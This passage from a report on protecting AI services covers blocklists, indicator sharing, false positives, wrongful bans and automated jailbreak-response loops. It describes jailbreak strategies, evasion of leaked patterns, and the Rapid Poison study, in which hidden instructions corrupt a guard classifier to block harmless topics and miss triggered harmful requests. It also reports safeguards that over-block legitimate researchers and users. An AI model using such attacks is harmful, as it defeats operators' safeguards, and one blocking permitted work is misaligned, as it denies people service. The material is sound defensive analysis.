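Defenders often share indicators of compromise with little explanation. DomainTools, a company that tracks internet domains, notes that an indicator was originally a cluster of linked observations. But analysts usually get only an address or file hash. Someone who finds the entry a year later can't tell why anyone listed it or whether it is still dangerous.

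The chess entries might look like this, with invented expiry periods.

| Entry | Source | Confidence | Response | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three payment cards | The 15 storytelling accounts | High | Refuse the sign-up | One year |
| Two server addresses | Both groups of accounts; the server has one customer | High | Refuse the request | 30 days |
| Template, similarity above 0.93 | The first 40 accounts | Medium | Send for review | 90 days |

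Recording the source lets the maintainer remove every entry from a source that proves unreliable. The confidence level helps determine the response, so that nobody is banned because of a guess. The expiry date should reflect how long the value is likely to stay with the same person. Netlas' *The Pyramid of Pain* groups hashes, addresses and domains together partly because they go out of date relatively quickly. An address can pass to a new customer as soon as the operator stops renting it. A payment card usually stays with one person until it expires, though that person may be a theft victim.

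Confidence can also fall gradually:

confidence after t days = starting confidence × 0.5^(t ÷ h)

Here h is the half-life, the number of days confidence takes to halve. Suppose an address starts at 90% confidence with a half-life of 14 days, and the provider refuses requests above 80% and reviews those above 40%. The provider would refuse requests from the address for a little over two days, review them for another two weeks and then ignore the entry. A newly confirmed attack from the same address would reset the confidence to 90%.

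An entry may outlast the evidence for it. If the provider deletes the chess prompts after 30 days, the template entry stays active for another 60 days. The maintainer should therefore store a short explanation with the entry, including the reason for the narrow threshold.

### Public attack collections and published indicators

A company's own logs contain only the attacks it has received, so defenders also take entries from outside. The largest public collections are too big to list by hand. Hong and colleagues released JailbreakDB, which has 445,752 jailbreaks from 48 sources and stores each jailbreak as a system prompt and a user prompt. Giving each jailbreak its own entry would fill 45 lists in Foundry, so the collection is more useful as a source of embeddings, or of recurring templates that one pattern can cover.

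JailbreakDB also has 1,094,122 harmless prompts from 14 sources. A maintainer can test an entry against them before using it to block customers' requests. If the entry matches 50 of them, its false positive rate is about 46 in a million. The rate on customers' requests may be quite different, because customers don't write like the prompts in a research collection.

A prompt in JailbreakDB may not work on a particular provider's model. When Hong and colleagues tested 20 attacks on 11 models, the measured success depended on the target model, on which other model helped to write the attack, and on how they judged the answers. Untested entries from JailbreakDB should probably start with low confidence.

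Threat reports are another source, though their indicators don't always suit a provider's blocklist. For example, Anthropic names the malware that the Russian-speaking spies used, which helps the spies' targets more than it helps other model providers. Accounts, cards and recent addresses are the most useful indicators for providers, but companies rarely publish them because they include personal data.

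### Exchange between companies

Private exchange avoids some of that problem. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement, which Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes. It covers three kinds of information:

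- flaws in models and their safeguards, such as jailbreaks
- threats, including suspected attackers and their indicators
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons

Members may use the information they receive only for safety and security, for example to improve detection, test models or prepare for incidents. Because the members are competitors, this limit also bars a company from using a rival's list of suspicious accounts to look for sales. The Forum also built legal and technical systems to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law.

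The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported in February 2026 that members had shared collections of jailbreaks, among other things, and planned to try sharing with companies outside the Forum. It says the exchange has supported members' efforts to improve security, but gives no count of entries shared or attacks stopped.

Cooperation on distillation came later. The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*, citing Bloomberg, reported that the three companies had started sharing information through the Forum. The think tank FDD (2026) describes the cooperation as a plan, announced on 6 April, that includes reporting publicly on Chinese distillation attempts. FDD calls this a strong first step but argues that further sharing will need more explicit government oversight.

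Distillation is hard to block with shared content entries. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists methods such as asking a model to show its reasoning, to improve somebody else's reasoning, or to explain how it would grade an answer. The Forum warns that every method on its list also has benign uses. An entry that matched requests to explain a grade would also match requests from teachers and software testers at every company that loaded it. Sharing the attacking accounts' payment and network details together with the prompts would be more useful.

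### Exchange with governments

The White House memo of April 2026 also said that the US government planned to share intelligence on distillation with American companies, as New Kerala's *US Flags Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* (2026) reports. The joint advisory followed on 8 September. Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies* gives its three immediate recommendations for AI companies:

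1. Detect suspicious prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour.
2. Subtly alter the answers to suspected distillers.
3. Share intelligence so that model providers, cloud platforms and API aggregators can match up their records.

The warning signs that SecureWorld describes are mostly behaviour, which belongs at the top of Bianco's pyramid. For example, companies should compare an account's usage with its subscription, and look for new accounts that reach their maximum usage immediately. The advisory also describes four tactics that are missing from ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. One is choosing the account and provider for each request to minimise costs. Such signs are hard for an operator to remove, but a company can't paste them into a blocklist and has to build its own detector from its own logs.

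The Forum's agreement provides for some of the sharing that the advisory wants, but its six members don't include the developer of Grok, which the advisory lists among the copied models, or the independent aggregators that resell access. SecureWorld overlooks this agreement when it writes that competing laboratories have no established mechanism for such sharing. It also notes that the advisory doesn't say who should organise the exchange or what legal protection the participants would have.

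### Why shared lists go stale, and what they reveal

Sharing takes time because one company has to confirm an indicator and clear it with lawyers before another can load it. If that takes seven days and the operator changes addresses every five, each entry arrives after the operator has left, though it can still block the next person to use the address. A jailbreak entry becomes outdated when a provider retrains its model so that the listed prompt no longer works, but the provider may keep spending effort on matching it.

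Copying can make an old entry look newly confirmed. Suppose company A sends an address to B, B passes it to C, and C's list comes back to A. Unless each copy names the original source, A may count C's entry as independent evidence and become more confident in the address. The Forum's brief warns that sharing can also burden participants with too much information that lacks context or priority.

A list also gives information to any attacker who obtains it. The attacker can look up their own addresses and accounts, stop using the listed ones and conclude that the others are safe for now. Content entries reveal even more, because an attacker who has the blocked phrase or pattern can test new wordings against it until one passes, without sending the provider any requests. A list of jailbreaks may also teach some readers new attacks. The Forum plans to share some of its tools and resources only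 privately, because it considers them too sensitive to publish.

Even if a blocklist is secret, attackers can learn something about it each time it blocks a request. When a prompt matches an entry, Foundry returns an error that identifies the custom blocklist responsible. This helps the deployer find a faulty entry, but if the deployer's software passes the whole error on to users, attackers learn which list they hit. The travel agency could log the details and show the customer a general message.

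In the chess case, the colleague shares the two server addresses with other providers, along with their 30-day expiry. She keeps the template private because, if it leaked, the operator would know which wording to avoid, and any provider that loaded it would risk blocking honest chess players.

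## Setting thresholds, and who is blocked by mistake

The number of honest users a provider blocks depends on how rare attacks are and how good its detector is. Suppose 1,000 of a provider's 10 million sessions are attacks, and its detector has 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate.

1. The detector flags 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 attacks.
2. It also flags 0.001 × 9,999,000 ≈ 10,000 harmless sessions.
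3. Only 900 of about 10,900 alarms, or 8%, are right.

The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000 harmless sessions, for half of the alarms to be correct at the same recall.

An 8% chance of an attack may still justify a refusal, depending on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Refusing makes sense if

probability of an attack > W ÷ (W + M)

where W is the harm from refusing a harmless request and M is the harm from answering an attack. At 8%, M has to be more than about 11 times W. Help with a dangerous pathogen easily passes that test, but one more copied chess explanation doesn't. Banning an account does more harm than refusing a request, so it needs a higher probability.

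### Why repeated flags help less than expected

A provider can wait for several flags before it acts against an account. Suppose every account has 30 sessions, so the 10 million sessions come from about 333,000 accounts. If false alarms strike at random, the chance that a harmless account gets at least three is about

(30 × 29 × 28 ÷ 6) × 0.001³ = 4,060 × 0.000000001 ≈ 0.000004

The provider would then act against one or two harmless accounts, compared with about 9,900 if it acted on a single flag. An attacker who ran 30 attack sessions from one account would almost certainly reach three flags, but one who used a new account for each attack would not.

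But false alarms aren't spread randomly across users. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 20% of a security teacher's sessions because the lessons are about break-ins. The teacher then has a 96% chance of reaching three flags. If one account in 1,000 belongs to someone like this teacher, the rule catches about 320 of them. The 1,000 attacks might come from 33 accounts, which would make up only 9% of the accounts caught, hardly better than the 8% for single alarms.

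Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Fable 5 show why mistaken blocks cluster among certain users. Anthropic deliberately blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, to be surer of stopping the dangerous ones. It intends to allow security courses and certifications, but it blocks penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and exploit development. A teacher whose students practise these skills therefore works close to the boundary between allowed and blocked requests throughout the term.

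*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would produce many false positives. Flagged requests fell back to a weaker model. In August, a retrained classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, so most of the earlier ones had involved requests that Anthropic was willing to allow two months later. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

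A single request can also cause several flags. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* warns that a user who switches back to the stronger model may trigger another fallback, because the original request is still part of the conversation. A provider that counts flags should count repeated flags from the same request as one.

OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, has used this kind of escalation. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, describes how repeated flags can cause all of a user's requests to be sent to a weaker model. Vaughan also cites dozens of false positives that developers reported on the tool's public forum. These reports show that false positives happen but not how often, since developers don't report sessions that went well. According to *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI plans to check individual requests instead of whole accounts in most cases. A wrongly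 flagged developer would then keep the stronger model for unrelated work.

### Lee's synthetic dataset

To choose a threshold, a provider needs correctly labelled examples of attacks and harmless sessions. Lee knows of no public collection of this kind, partly because a provider that released one would reveal which attacks had got through and how it detects them. Lee therefore released a simulated log in September 2026 that mixes adaptive campaigns with sessions from five types of harmless user, including researchers. A detector made of decision trees gives each session nine probabilities, one for "harmless" and one for each of eight types of attack.

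About 98% of the sessions are harmless, so software that labelled everything harmless would be 98% accurate. Lee uses macro-F1 instead of accuracy, which is the plain average of the F1 scores for the nine labels. That software would score 0.99 on harmless sessions and 0 on each type of attack, for a macro-F1 of only 0.11.

Choosing the most probable label for each session gives a macro-F1 of 0.295. Suppose a session has a 90% chance of being harmless, a 7% chance of being distillation and a 3% chance of being a jailbreak. This rule labels it harmless, even though 7% is very high for something as rare as distillation.

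Lee's best rule accepts "harmless" only if its probability is at least 95%. Otherwise, it divides the probability of each type of attack by a threshold for that type and picks the largest result, provided that it is at least 1. For example, a 7% probability of distillation divided by a threshold of 2% gives 3.5, and a 3% probability of a jailbreak divided by a threshold of 5% gives 0.6, so the rule picks distillation. Macro-F1 rises to 0.489, and accuracy rises from 98.3% to 99.2%. The F1 score rises from 0 to 0.65 for distillation and from 0.01 to 0.83 for jailbreaks, but falls from 0.45 to 0.34 for stolen keys.

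Lee also graded the detector against three sets of labels, with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless sessions.

| Labels | Share of alarms that are right | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The simulator's own | 76.7% | 99.3% |
| Confirmed by an investigation | 36.0% | 80.1% |
| Everyday records of suspensions | 36.0% | 37.9% |

Most real teams have only the everyday records, which make a good detector look bad. In the simulation, analysts identify 10% of distillation sessions, after a median of 90 days. As a result, many correct alarms are counted as mistakes. The everyday records also list some innocent accounts as attackers, so the detector's measured recall probably falls when it correctly leaves them alone. A team that raised its threshold because of these figures would miss more attacks.

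The top row is too optimistic for a real service, where attacks probably make up much less than the 3.2% of sessions in Lee's test. Lee also wrote attackers' habits into the simulator, and the detector then rediscovered them. How much this inflates the results is an open question. Simulated accounts never change roles, but a real operator might move from jailbreaks to distillation. The dataset also cannot show how often a detector would flag a real biologist, because Lee based the users' behaviour on judgement and published estimates.

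### People behind shared addresses

Internet providers have run short of older IPv4 addresses, so many put hundreds or thousands of customers behind a single one. The customers usually don't know. If one of them attacks a service and the service blocks the address, the rest lose access too. *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address* (2020) describes a user who repeatedly had to prove they were human because someone else behind the same address was sending spam.

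Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, measured the problem around the start of 2025. In *One IP address, many users*, Giotsas and Fayed trained a classifier to recognise shared addresses, using signals such as the variety of devices and destinations in their traffic. It distinguished shared addresses from VPNs, proxies and ordinary addresses with 98% accuracy.

On the median shared address, 4.8% of requests looked automated, compared with 4.7% on other addresses. The average was lower for shared addresses, at 7% compared with 13.1%. Yet Cloudflare's customers rate-limited shared addresses three times as often, probably because a limit meant for one household counts 500 households on the same address as a single very busy client.

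Users in Africa and parts of Asia are affected most, because organisations in North America and Europe received the largest allocations of IP addresses decades ago. African networks also put more users behind each shared address. These measurements cover websites in general, and AI providers may set their limits differently. But a provider that blocks chatbot users by address would have the same problem. It could reduce the problem by recognising shared addresses and judging the accounts behind them separately.

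### Stolen keys and shared keys

The fall in Lee's score for stolen keys matters because the owner of a stolen key needs a new key, not a ban. If software labels a thief's session as ordinary harmful use, the case goes to the wrong team, which may ban the victim.

When many users share a deployer's key, one person's behaviour can make all of them lose access. For models with strong hacking skills, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* allows the company to temporarily cut off the whole organisation if the deployer hasn't labelled its users. If it has, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after warnings and a review by staff.

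On 18 April 2026, Anthropic suspended all of the more than 60 Claude accounts held by Belo, an Argentine payments company. In a notice quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*, Anthropic cited a high volume of suspicious signals and said its staff had reviewed them, but didn't name the policy Belo had supposedly broken. Belo's chief technology officer, Pato Molina, complained on X, and Anthropic restored access more than 15 hours after the suspension. According to Mint's *Fintech CTO slams Anthropic over mass Claude suspensions*, Anthropic apologised for the inconvenience after investigating the appeal. Molina called the suspension an apparent false positive, and the reversal supports that, but Anthropic hasn't publicly explained what went wrong.

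### Researchers and testers

People who test models send the prompts that safeguards are built to stop, and they can also look like distillers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because Anthropic's safeguards refused some test prompts and sent others to Claude Opus 4.8. As a result, everyone who relies on these organisations' results also knows less about the model.

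Sometimes nobody can establish whether a block was a mistake, so a provider can only guess whether to count it as a correct block or a false positive. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes a scientist who wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus. The work could have been legitimate, and Anthropic couldn't determine the researchers' intentions. It closed the accounts because the research was sensitive and the researchers had tried to hide it.

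### Blocks that an attacker provokes

An attacker can exploit these weaknesses to deny other people service. Anthropic's classifiers check everything Claude reads, including web pages and files, so text written by a stranger can trigger a fallback or a block in an honest user's conversation. A hostile customer of the travel agency could also keep breaking the provider's rules until the provider suspends the agency. Anthropic and OpenAI explain how such triggers work but don't describe any deliberate case, so it is unclear how often attackers do this.

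The best defence is to block only whoever caused the flag. If the log shows that suspicious text came from a web page, the provider can refuse to process the page without counting the flag against the account. Labels for individual users similarly protect the travel agency. The provider should also contact an established deployer before cutting it off, since an attacker gains much more from a suspension than from a few refused requests.

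### What ban and appeal figures measure

Anthropic publishes totals for bans and appeals. The table combines figures from its *Platform Security* (2025) and the January and July 2026 editions of *System Trust and Reporting*. For late 2025, the table uses Anthropic's appeal figures as reproduced by No AI Lockout, a campaign for people who have lost their accounts.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
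|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) recorded 690,000 bans and 35,000 appeals in the first half of 2025. A year later, the number of bans was more than 16 times as high. Some of the rise may come from a change in what Anthropic counts. The 2025 edition mentions only Anthropic's usage policy, while the 2026 editions add its terms of service and supported-region rules.

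Only about 3.5% of the people banned in early 2026 appealed, so the last column is not an error rate. If the 42,000 reversals were the only mistakes, 0.4% of the bans were wrong. The number of wrongful bans rises to 1.2 million if Anthropic was wrong as often about people who didn't appeal as about those who did. An operator with thousands of disposable accounts has little reason to appeal, which suggests the true number is lower. But some innocent people move to another service instead of appealing, and reviewers can uphold a wrongful ban.

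A reversal doesn't always prove an error either. The Appeals Centre, which handles disputes between users and online platforms in the European Union, decides many cases in the user's favour by default because the platform never sent the disputed content (*Transparency Report*, 2026). The European Commission reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed. Anthropic's 10.6% is lower, but many of the platforms' decisions concerned single posts, and a low share can also mean that reviewers are strict.

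The false positive rate is the number of wrongful bans divided by the number of all harmless accounts. Anthropic's reports don't include its total number of accounts, so readers couldn't calculate this rate even with a correct count of wrongful bans.

OpenAI's figures are even harder to interpret. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for government requests and child safety reports but none for bans or appeals. OpenAI's European data count warnings as suspensions, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, so the totals overstate how many people lost access. The passage on accuracy in OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024 describes how staff review violations but gives no error rate for bans.

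A provider could estimate its error rate by drawing 1,000 bans at random, whether or not anyone appealed, and giving them to reviewers who don't know the original decision. If 50 turned out to be wrong, the rate would probably be between about 4% and 6%. Reviewers would need an "unknown" category for cases like the chikungunya proposal.

### Remedies for wrongful blocks

Graded responses limit the harm from mistakes before anyone has to complain. When Claude Opus 5 falls back to an older model, the user sees a notice and still gets an answer. A provider can tolerate more false positives of this kind than wrongful bans, because W is smaller, but it may then keep a wide safety margin indefinitely. Mistakes can also cost users money, since Anthropic charges for some requests that it refuses before producing any output, including those flagged for biology. The charges are meant to disrupt coordinated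 attacks on its safeguards, and Anthropic chose the categories with the lowest false positive rates for them.

Human review helps most where a mistake would do the most damage, such as when a ban would cut off a whole company. It can't cover every ban, because Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in six months come to about 63,000 a day, and spending five minutes on each would occupy roughly 650 full-time reviewers. Belo's case shows that review can also fail, perhaps because the reviewers relied on the same signals the software used. Evidence the software hadn't used, such as the company's payment history, might have helped them.

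A useful notice includes the rule the user supposedly broke and roughly when, so that they can contest the decision. It doesn't have to reveal the indicator that flagged them. OpenAI's 2024 report describes automatic warnings before an account is closed, which give honest users time to change what they are doing or explain it. Attackers get the same warning, so a provider may reasonably skip it for a confirmed campaign.

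Users who are blocked by mistake can appeal only after they have lost access, so the value of an appeal depends on how quickly it is resolved. OpenAI's limits on suspicious hacking activity last seven days, and a user who needs access sooner has to contact support. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* directs banned users to a form, which they must open while logged in to the banned account. People on Anthropic's individual plans can still export their data after a ban for misuse. An export would preserve their conversation histories, the kind of record Molina feared Belo had lost.

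Verified access suits the security teacher and the biologist best, because their work will keep triggering false alarms however many appeals they win. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot for security work, in which individuals prove their identity and companies apply for their teams. Anthropic has separate programmes for security and the life sciences. The life sciences programme admits organisations, so an independent biologist may be unable to join. The security programme doesn't yet include Claude Opus 5.5.

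Identity checks can themselves lead to bans. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports complaints from people who lost their accounts after showing Russian documents. A passport proves citizenship, not residence, so a Russian living in Berlin would show the same document as one in Moscow. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* also rules out temporary paper documents, which may be all that some refugees have.

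Knowing who a user is also doesn't establish what they intend. Leong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* that the person behind the chikungunya proposal was affiliated with a military research institute, so an identity check might only have confirmed that a real scientist was asking. Anthropic restricted some other suspicious accounts to older models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which reduces the help a malicious researcher gets without cutting off an innocent one.

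## Updating a blocklist automatically

In the chess case, staff wrote each blocklist entry by hand and later narrowed the one that stopped an amateur player. Jailbreaks change too quickly to be handled by hand. Sangfor, a Chinese security company, sells a guard classifier to other businesses. Its staff used to need between a few days and a couple of weeks to update the classifier for a new threat. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that they could handle three or four threats a month. Since April 2026, software has done most of this work.

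Automation also creates a new risk. The software learns from text that attackers wrote, so an attacker can try to teach it the wrong thing.

### The update loop

Suppose attackers discover that a model answers forbidden questions when asked to speak as the lidless teapot. An automated response to this attack has seven steps.

1. Find a successful attack. Somebody notices that the model answered a teapot prompt it should have refused.
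2. Confirm it. Staff or a second model check that the answer really is harmful.
3. Generate variants. A language model rewrites the prompt many times, with different wording and different forbidden questions.
4. Derive a rule or retrain. Software turns the variants into text patterns or adds them to the guard classifier's training data.
5. Test on harmless traffic, including questions from people such as the teacher whose pupils keep typing the phrase.
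6. Release the new version.
7. Expire rules that no longer catch anything.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives timings for some of these steps. It covers the classifiers that stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Ming and colleagues give timings for Sangfor.

| Step | What delays it | Reported time | What happens meanwhile |
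|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Nobody reads most answers | None | The jailbreak works for anyone who has it |
| Confirm | Staff have to collect examples and describe the attack | 2 hours at Sangfor | Users pass the jailbreak on |
| Generate variants | Some variants are faulty and need replacing | 8 hours at Sangfor | Attackers write variants of their own |
| Retrain | Computing time | 6 hours at Sangfor, 30–40 minutes at Anthropic | The old classifier still makes the decisions |
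| Test | Rare kinds of harmless request are hard to collect | 1–2 hours at Anthropic | The fix exists but protects nobody |
| Release | Every product that uses the classifier needs the new version | Sometimes days at Anthropic | Some products may still be open to attack |
| Expire | Few people complain about an old rule | None | The rule may go on blocking honest users |

Sangfor's process takes about 16 hours in total, or 24 if the classifier needs extra training, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. These times exclude the wait before anyone notices the attack, which can matter more:

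successful attacks before the fix = attacks per day × (days to notice + days to fix)

Suppose the teapot jailbreak succeeds 200 times a day and the provider takes nine days to notice. If the provider then takes 65 hours to fix it by hand, about 2,340 attacks succeed in total. An automated fix that takes 16 hours reduces the total by 17%, to about 1,930. Noticing after two days and still making the fix by hand would reduce it to about 940.

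### Noticing that an attack has worked

Anthropic's 2025 report describes three ways to find new jailbreaks sooner. The company offered outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for a jailbreak that worked across many weapons questions. It also hired firms to watch public forums and black markets, and ran slower, more powerful classifiers over finished conversations. With these measures, Anthropic expected a highly effective jailbreak of this kind to be publicly available on no more than one day in every five to ten, but the report doesn't give the actual number of days.

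A company can also attack its own product before anyone else does. OpenAI uses automated attackers against Atlas, its web browser with a built-in AI agent. When these attackers found a new class of prompt injections, OpenAI retrained the agent's model and strengthened the safeguards around it. OpenAI has admitted that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved" (Fortune, 2025), so it makes sense to invest in quick repairs.

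Sangfor looks for conversations unlike anything in its classifier's training data. The software computes an embedding of each one and compares it with the ten nearest training examples:

novelty = average of (1 − cosine similarity) over the ten nearest examples

It keeps conversations that score higher than 99% of the training examples do against one another, and clusters them. Once a cluster has 30 conversations, staff decide whether it shows a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what customers talk about, or noise. In practice, Sangfor learns of most new harms from its customers. For example, a bank might complain that the classifier let gambling requests through.

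A guard that adapts quickly can still miss attacks that don't trigger an update. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guard classifier that updates itself when a prompt looks unusual, and that needed a median of two training steps to adapt to a new jailbreak. Ming and colleagues tested it on two kinds of misinformation written in ordinary language, and neither triggered an update. On one of them, false claims about territorial sovereignty, its F1 score was 0.19, while Sangfor's retrained classifier scored 0.99. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a classifier built elsewhere can't be expected to match Sangfor's definition of which territorial claims are harmful.

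### Rapid Response

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) introduced this form of the loop in *Rapid Response*. They had seen new defences fail within hours of release, and proposed that providers instead aim to block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples of it.

They tested the idea on six attack strategies, such as writing the request in a cipher or leading the model towards it over a long conversation. For each strategy, a language model generated about 1,000 variants from the examples the defender had seen. Each of the five defences then used the variants in a different way.

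| Defence | How it uses the variants |
|---|---|
| Text patterns | A language model writes a pattern to match each one |
| Retrained guard classifier | The classifier trains on them and on an equal number of harmless prompts |
| Embedding classifier | A simple classifier learns to separate their embeddings from harmless ones |
| Guard classifier with examples | The classifier sees the five most similar attacks beside each new prompt |
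| Defensive reminder | A language model writes a reminder of the rules to add to users' prompts |

The retrained guard classifier did best. Given one example of each attack strategy, it cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by 99.6%, averaged across three models. Peng and colleagues also altered each strategy, as an attacker might after being blocked, and success on these altered attacks fell by 93.6%. About 12% of all attacks succeeded when the classifier trained only on the original examples, repeated many times, compared with 1.3% when it trained on the full set of variants.

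Text patterns were nearly as quick to learn, cutting the success of same-kind attacks more than fifteenfold after one example. They did much worse on the altered attacks, which kept the strategy but changed the characters that a pattern matches. The cipher examples, for instance, used shifted letters or number codes, and the altered version used Morse code. A pattern for long runs of numbers can't match dots and dashes, whereas a classifier may learn that an encoded request is suspicious in any code. The software also rejected any pattern that matched a known harmless prompt, which probably made the patterns narrower still by favouring those tied to the details of one example.

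False matches also add up as patterns accumulate. The software tried to write a pattern for every example and variant, up to about 6,000 in all, and blocked any prompt that matched at least one. If each pattern wrongly matched one harmless prompt in a million, together they could block up to 0.6% of harmless traffic.

The retrained classifier refused only slightly more harmless prompts than before. However, the harmless prompts for training and testing both came from WildChat, so the increase might be larger on a provider's own traffic.

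### The assumption behind the results

Peng and colleagues assume that a provider can recognise a successful attack after the model has answered. In their benchmark, a separate model identified the successes, and the defences received only confirmed attacks. The 99.6% therefore measures how well the loop works once a successful attack has been recognised. If a provider notices new techniques that account for 60% of successful attacks, fixing them all perfectly would still leave the other 40% unaddressed.

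Peng and colleagues warn that the approach may be inadequate if a single answer can cause serious damage. Anthropic argues that an amateur trying to make a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a fix within days would still interrupt the work. It acknowledges that someone might get a useful plan from one short conversation and carry it out without further help.

### Automatic updates in production

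Anthropic adopted Rapid Response for its weapons safeguards. To test it, the company took about 16,000 prompts from people it had invited to attack an earlier classifier and split them by date. Training on variants of the older half reduced the attack success rate on the newer half from 11% to 0.53%. This test is more realistic than Peng and colleagues' because people wrote the later attacks, although all the attackers took part in the same exercise.

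The update also increased false positives on a set of graduate-level biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought that adding more harmless biology to the training data would probably solve this.

An update to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 had a similar side effect. Amazon researchers had found a way round the model's hacking safeguards, and the US government responded on 12 June with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The technique had exposed only abilities that weaker models already had, so honest users faced serious disruption for a small gain in security.

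Sangfor's results show that an update can also reduce false positives. For each new threat, language models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. Many of the harmless ones closely resemble attacks, such as advice against gambling in the gambling category. The software then keeps every example that the current classifier gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, and discards many of the easy ones.

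One update to Sangfor's classifier cut the share of harmless role-play it blocked from 66.9% to 1.7%, while the share of role-play attacks it caught rose from 97.4% to 97.7%. In two months, the software dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a less common language that the models generating the examples didn't know well, and staff took over.

### Rapid Poison

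Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, tested what a saboteur could do to this kind of loop. They built their own copy, in which a Gemini model wrote about three variants of each of 900 known jailbreaks. They trained the guard classifier on these variants, about 3,000 in total, and on 3,000 harmless prompts. The saboteur could corrupt 18 of the 900 jailbreaks, and through them about 1% of the training data, but couldn't change the harmless prompts or the labels.

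| What the saboteur aimed at | Result |
|---|---|
| Harmless multiple-choice questions | 100% blocked |
| Harmless questions in JSON, a common data format | 100% blocked |
| Harmless questions about professional law | 98% blocked |
| Harmless questions that mention ChatGPT | 95% blocked |
| Harmful requests containing a hidden trigger | 96% missed |

A saboteur might want to make a model refuse to discuss a particular subject or a rival company. Widespread false positives could also force the provider to raise its threshold, which would let more jailbreaks through.

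Rapid Response is effective because it generates imitations of observed attacks, but this step also makes it vulnerable. The generator has to process hostile text closely to imitate it, and may follow instructions in that text. The loop then multiplies the output and labels all of it as attacks. Confirming that the original attack works doesn't help, because jailbreaks containing such instructions still work.

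An overall accuracy test may miss the damage too. Huang and colleagues' corrupted classifiers still scored at least 90% on held-out examples of each attack strategy. Suppose 1% of a provider's harmless requests mentioned ChatGPT and the corrupted classifier blocked 95% of them. The overall false positive rate would rise by less than one percentage point, but people asking about ChatGPT would hardly be able to use the service.

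Huang and colleagues tried two defences. In one, a language model inspected each jailbreak before it reached the generator. The model wrongly flagged 3.8% of clean examples and missed 10.3% of corrupted ones on average, rising to 24.1% for the hardest type. At the average rate, a saboteur would have to submit about 175 corrupted examples to get 18 through, and the model would flag the other 157, giving the provider plenty of warning. Discarding flagged examples is safer than cleaning them, since cleaning emptied 35% of them and left traces of the corruption in another 56%.

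The other defence replaced the generator with a model trained to resist prompt injection, which reduced false positives on professional law from 98% to zero. But the corrupted examples came from fixed templates, and other researchers have broken the same model with attacks that adapt to it. The hidden trigger also worked when Huang and colleagues put corrupted samples directly into the training data, so protecting the generator isn't enough if hostile text can enter that data another way.

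Huang and colleagues did all of this on a copy of the loop, and a real provider may have checks that the copy lacked. Before publishing, they told the companies they thought might be affected.

### An older case: worm signatures

Network defenders had the same problem twenty years earlier with worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one computer to another. Analysts working by hand couldn't keep up with new worms, so researchers built software that collected suspicious network traffic, looked for recurring byte sequences and turned them into blocking rules, called signatures.

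Some of the suspicious traffic was always harmless noise. Polygraph's developers reported that their signature generator could produce good signatures even if 80% of its samples were noise. *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) showed that 50% was enough to defeat it when an attacker designed the noise. The paper attributed this to the collection step, where developers had paid little or no attention to filtering out noise.

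The percentages for Polygraph and Rapid Response aren't comparable, because the systems learn in different ways. But the developers of both had planned for accidental errors, and an attacker did far more damage with deliberate ones. Decoy endpoints have the same weakness as the traffic collectors that fed Polygraph, because anyone who finds one can choose what it records.

Attackers can also tamper with public collections of jailbreaks. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a guard that searches for new jailbreak datasets on a schedule set by its user, such as weekly or monthly, and adds them to its knowledge without human review. The guard uses popularity as a rough sign of quality, but someone with enough fake accounts could inflate a dataset's popularity.

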